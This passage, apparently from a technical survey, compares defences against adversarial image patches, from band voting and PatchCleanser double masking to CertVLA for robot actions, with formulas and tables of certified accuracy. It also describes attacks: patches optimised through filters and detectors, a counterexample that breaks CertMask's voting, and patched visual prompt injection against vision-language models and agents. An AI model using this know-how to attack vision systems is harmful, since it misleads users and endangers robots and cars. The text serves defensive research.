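A patch can change only the votes of bands that overlap it. For a patch of width m, the first such band starts b − 1 columns to its left and the last starts at its final column, which makes m + b − 1 bands. In the worst case, the attacker switches all of these votes from the leading label to the runner-up, and each switch cuts the lead by two. The prediction is therefore safe if

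lead > 2(m + b − 1)

For an image 224 pixels wide, with bands of 19 pixels and a patch of 32 pixels (2% of the image), the attacker can change 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 votes, so the lead must exceed 100. If only two labels receive votes, a result of 163 to 61 is certified but 162 to 62 is not, because the attacker might force a tie.

The formula does not include the patch's height, so the same certificate covers a strip 32 pixels wide that runs from the top of the image to the bottom, or 14% of the image. But even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 224, so these bands cannot certify a patch wider than 93 pixels.

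Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks instead of bands. With blocks of 19 by 19 pixels, the 32-pixel patch would touch 5% of the blocks, compared with 22% of the bands. However, a block shows the classifier less than 1% of the image, while a band shows it 8.5%. In their tests on small images, the bands gave higher certified accuracy.

On ImageNet, their defence certified 13.9% of photographs against patches of 42 by 42 pixels, and its accuracy without an attack was only 44.6%. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, raised both figures by using a vision transformer to classify the bands. A transformer can drop completely blank tokens, which also saves time. Against 2% patches, their largest model certified 38.3% of photographs, and its accuracy without an attack was 69.3%. Part of the gain came from better training, since their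 own ResNet-50 certified 18.3%. A transformer of similar size certified 31.6%.

Using only every tenth band cut the time for 1,024 images from 31.5 to 3.2 seconds. Certified accuracy was then 36.9% for both 1% and 2% patches. The two figures probably match because, by the formula, patches 23 and 32 pixels wide can each touch at most five of the remaining bands, so both proofs need the same lead.

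### Limiting what each feature can see

In an ordinary ResNet-50, a small patch lies inside the windows of most features. *PatchGuard* instead uses a network in which each feature depends on a smaller window, for example 17 by 17 pixels. If neighbouring windows are 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can affect at most (32 + 17 − 1) / 8 = 6 features along each axis, or 36 of the 676 in the grid.

Averaging would still let those 36 features decide the label if their values were large enough. For each label, the defence therefore removes the 6-by-6 group of features with the most evidence for that label before adding up the rest. If an attacker puts a lot of evidence for "toaster" into the patch, the defence removes the group containing it, and a small amount is not enough to change the label.

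The proof assumes the worst case for every possible patch location. In that case, the patch removes all evidence for the right label in its own group, and the defence then removes another group that supported the right label. A wrong label keeps at most the evidence it had outside the patch's group. If the right label still has the most evidence wherever the patch is placed, no patch of that size can change the prediction.

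This certified 26.0% of ImageNet photographs against 2% patches. Small windows make it hard to recognise whole objects, though, and accuracy without an attack was about 55%. The removed group also has to match the patch size. As Salman and colleagues point out, a version set for one size gives no guarantee against larger patches.

### Two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids this loss of accuracy by showing an ordinary classifier nearly the whole image. It uses a set of square masks, usually 36, positioned so that at least one hides the entire patch wherever it is.

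Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a dog as "cat". In the first round, the defence classifies 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label. The attacker can't make the classifier label all 36 copies "cat", because in at least one copy the mask covers the patch and the classifier labels it "dog".

If the labels disagree, the defence adds a second mask to each copy with a minority label, trying every mask in turn. If the first mask hides the patch, all the second-round copies give "dog", and the defence accepts this unanimous answer. If the first mask does not hide the patch, one of the second masks does, and that copy gives "dog", so the copies cannot all agree on a wrong label. If no minority label gets unanimous agreement in the second round, the defence outputs the majority label.

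The proof needs one condition, which researchers can check on a clean photograph: the classifier must give the right label under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 cases to check, counting those in which both masks are in the same place. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each axis, the masks have this size:

step between masks = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

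side of the mask = p + step − 1

The next table applies these formulas to a 224-pixel image with six positions along each axis and adds the certified accuracy that Xiang and colleagues measured with a vision transformer.

| Patch side | Patch area | Mask side | Most of the image hidden by two masks | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 pixels | 1% | 56 pixels | 13% | 66.4% |
| 32 pixels | 2% | 64 pixels | 16% | 62.1% |
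| 39 pixels | 3% | 69 pixels | 19% | 59.0% |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 90 pixels | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 130 pixels | 65% | 20.5% |

For a 160-pixel patch, the smallest moving patch that worked on LLaVA, the classifier would have to be right with up to 88% of the image hidden, which would be possible for few photographs.

Accuracy without an attack was 83.9% at the 2% setting, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model. The main drawback is the running time, which was about 0.67 seconds per image for the version with 36 masks. A faster version took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% of images against 2% patches.

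The guarantee depends on the defender's estimate of the patch. Overestimating the patch's size gradually lowers certified accuracy, while underestimating it can invalidate the proof. Certified accuracy also depends on the patch's shape and on the number of patches. On 500 photographs, it was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image and 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. It was 45.8% against two separate 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% square.

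A certified accuracy of 62.1% is also measured on a labelled test set. Checking whether the guarantee holds requires the correct label and a clean image, so a user with a new photograph can't find out whether it is covered. More photographs can be certified if the defence only has to raise an alarm, as in Minority Reports. Xiang and colleagues certified up to 74.3% that way. However, an attacker could then trigger alarms constantly, which might be enough to stop a driverless car.

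### The figures from 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest numbers, using a single round of masks. It arranges the masks so that exactly k of them hide the patch completely, with k = 6 in the main tests. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the defence outputs that label. Otherwise it outputs the majority label.

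| Defence on ImageNet | No attack | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| *PatchGuard* | 54–55% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| Salman and colleagues | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| Xiang and colleagues | 84% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Lyu and colleagues | 84–85% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% |

The last row should be read with caution, because the four theorems in *CertMask* concern how many masks it takes to cover every patch and do not establish that the voting rule then picks the right label. Suppose six of 36 masks hide the patch and give six votes for the correct label, "dog". If an attacker turns 29 of the remaining votes into "cat" and leaves one as "dog", "dog" has seven votes. No label then has exactly six votes, so the defence outputs "cat". Pixels that do this may be hard to find, but a certificate has to rule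 them out. The 62.1% is therefore the safer figure for 2% patches. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to images with several labels, still treats PatchCleanser as the best defence of its kind for single labels.

Defences can also cover larger patches by giving a weaker guarantee. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the right label stays among the model's top k predictions. Its method still certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of samples at a patch size of 96 pixels.

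A defence that works on ImageNet can fail on other images. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic signs for two networks, against patches covering 2.4% of the image. The networks had not been trained on masked signs and often misclassified them. Training with masks raised the certified shares to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

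The same experiment shows that certified accuracy can be far below the accuracy measured under an actual attack. With the original networks, PatchCleanser still read 72.8% and 74.6% of signs correctly when they carried a real adversarial patch. That patch was optimised against the undefended network, so a better attack might reduce accuracy much further. Accuracy under the strongest possible attack lies between the certified and measured figures.

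### One guarantee for every position

These proofs consider every position separately and assume the worst possible pixels at each. They therefore hold for stationary patches, moving patches and patches whose position the attacker chooses, which are the hardest to defend against. Certified accuracy is the same for a 2% moving patch as for a 2% patch made for one photograph and one spot, even though the attacker doesn't know where the moving patch will appear.

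This is more protection than a defender needs if they expect only moving patches. A certificate for that case would have to show that no single pattern succeeds at more than a certain share of positions. None of the proofs above uses the restriction that the pattern must be the same at every position, because masking and voting process each image separately.

A certificate covers a physically moving patch in every frame where the patch fits within the certified size. In the earlier camera example, a half-metre patch reaches 2% of the frame at about 3.7 metres, so a certificate for 2% would no longer apply once the camera came closer than that.

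### Smoothing out sharp changes

Defences without proofs are usually faster and often look better in tests. Naseer and colleagues start from the observation that optimised patches contain abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Their defence, local gradients smoothing, measures those differences, divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, and selects the blocks where the average difference is high. It then darkens the pixels there in proportion to the local difference. ("Gradient" here means the change in brightness across the image, not the slopes that the attacker uses.)

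They compared it with several other filters on Inception v3. The 2% and 4% patches were optimised for one photograph and one position. The 10% patch was a universal "toaster" patch of the kind Brown and colleagues introduced.

| Defence | No attack | 2% stationary | 4% stationary | 10% universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 71.1% | 70.9% | 69.4% | 90.5% |
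| Digital watermarking | 52.8% | 67.7% | 64.6% | 80% |
| Median filter | 70.6% | 63.9% | 59.8% | 49.1% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.0% | 45.0% | 22.0% | 45% |

The last column comes from 1,000 selected images that had all fooled the undefended classifier, so its percentages can't be compared directly with the others. Digital watermarking finds and processes the region that most influences the prediction. In a clean photograph that region is usually the object itself, so this defence does worse without an attack than with one.

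Filters that remove fine detail should weaken stationary patches most, because these tend to look like noise, while moving patches contain larger shapes. The median filter results fit this expectation, with the filter restoring most of the accuracy lost to stationary patches but only about half of the images with the universal patch. However, gradient smoothing removed both kinds, and the universal patch was much larger than the stationary ones, so size could also explain the difference. The moving patches were also much larger in the noise and JPEG tests on LLaVA.

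The patches in the table were made without accounting for the filter. Naseer and colleagues also tested an attacker who optimised the patch through each defence, approximating the gradients by ignoring the filter. A 2% patch succeeded in 88% of cases without a defence, 75% against the median filter and 73.3% against JPEG, but only 18% against gradient smoothing.

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) overturned that earlier result by optimising attacks through the complete preprocessing, which broke both gradient smoothing and digital watermarking. Levine and Feizi report that accuracy under gradient smoothing fell to 14%, almost the same as the 13.9% that their own defence guaranteed at the same patch size. A stronger attack could lower the 14% further, but not the guaranteed 13.9%.

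### Finding the patch, or moving the picture

Other defences try to locate the patch and paint over it. If they find it, its size hardly matters unless it is large enough to hide the object. However, the attacker can also optimise the patch to avoid detection by adding a term to the objective. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) detects patches by retrieving known examples and showing them to a vision-language model together with the new image. This needs no training, but it could miss a patch unlike the stored examples, and the detector is itself a model that patches can attack. In physical tests, the adversarial clothes described earlier succeeded against nine defended detectors, so there is little reason to rely on detection or filtering alone.

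Randomly shifting or cropping the input seems the most natural defence against a stationary patch, since the finished patches in the shift tests nearly always failed when moved by one pixel. Enlarging each image to 256 by 256 pixels and then cropping a random 224-by-224 section allows 1,089 alignments, and a patch optimised for only one of them should usually fail. The defence should make little difference to a moving patch.

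The shift tests probably exaggerate how much cropping helps. In those tests only the patch moved, whereas cropping moves the patch and its surroundings together, so a convolutional network may respond to the shifted picture much as it did to the original. Cropping is more likely to work on a vision transformer, where even a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every token.

An attacker who knows about the cropping can include it in the optimisation, which turns the stationary patch into a moving one with a small range. Random shifts could then force the attacker to use a larger patch, though they would not stop the attack. How much larger the patch would need to be is unknown. The ratio of 4 to 16 in the LLaVA experiment is for patches that could land anywhere, and a range of 33 pixels along each axis may require a far smaller increase. The experiment proposed earlier, which varies the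 range of movement at a constant patch size, would measure the value of this defence directly.

### Certificates for robot movements

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between the robot movements predicted from masked copies of the camera image. It doesn't require them to be identical, because movements are lists of continuous numbers and two sensible ones almost never match exactly. It covers the image with masks, as PatchCleanser does, and accepts the movement predicted under one mask only if the prediction stays within a tolerance when it adds each second mask. One of the second masks must hide the patch, so the accepted movement is always close to one that the model would have predicted without seeing the patch.

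The tolerance comes from clean trials, since hiding the gripper changes the movement more than hiding an empty corner does. A trial is certified when every movement in it passes, even if the patch moved between predictions. The patch has to fit inside a square of the stated size in each of the two camera views.

| Model, LIBERO simulator with patch attacks | Tasks completed | Completed and certified |
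|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained with masks | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% |

On a real robot arm controlled by π0.5, a patch lowered success from 90% to 40%. The defence raised it to 60%, with 30% certified, but each figure comes from only ten trials.

PatchCleanser's 62.1% certified accuracy on photographs holds against every patch of the stated size, whereas the robot percentages count trials that passed the check under the attacks tested. Another patch could make more movements fail the check, and when a movement fails, the robot carries on with an uncertified one. The proof shows only that a certified movement stays close to what the masked model would have done, which helps only if the masked model would have succeeded at the task. Other robot defences from 2026, such as *RECLAIM* and *Detect and Suppress*, target the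 patch itself instead of certifying movements.

### Why generated text is harder

Defences against patches for vision-language models lack comparable guarantees. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (2024) proposes SmoothVLM, a defence against patches that make a model write text chosen by the attacker. *PDA* (2026) changes the question instead of the image. It rephrases the question, splits it into simpler ones and takes a vote over the answers. This should help against an image optimised for one question, but less against the LLaVA patches, which Bailey and colleagues optimised to work with thousands of different requests. *PDA* leaves certification to future work.

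Masking and voting defences require answers that a program can compare. Two correct descriptions of a photograph may share few words, so correct answers can split the vote, while votes for the attacker's exact sentence all match. A defence could instead certify each token separately, but even a small failure rate per token would leave few long answers fully certified.

Hiding parts of the image is also a bigger problem for these models than for classifiers. A classifier can still recognise a dog with its tail covered. But if the user asks for the price on a web page, the mask that covers the price hides the answer, so the condition that PatchCleanser checks would fail even on an image with no patch. Nearly all narrow bands also do not include the price.

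A narrower guarantee looks more feasible for agents. A program could let an agent send an email only if the model generates the same email under every mask. At least one mask hides the patch, so a command that appears only because of the patch would be blocked. Each step would require dozens of model runs, and some legitimate commands would fail because a mask covered the button or text they depended on. For a 60-pixel patch, 36 masks would each hide about 15% of the screenshot. For a 160-pixel patch, each would hide 58%, so the agent could do little useful work.
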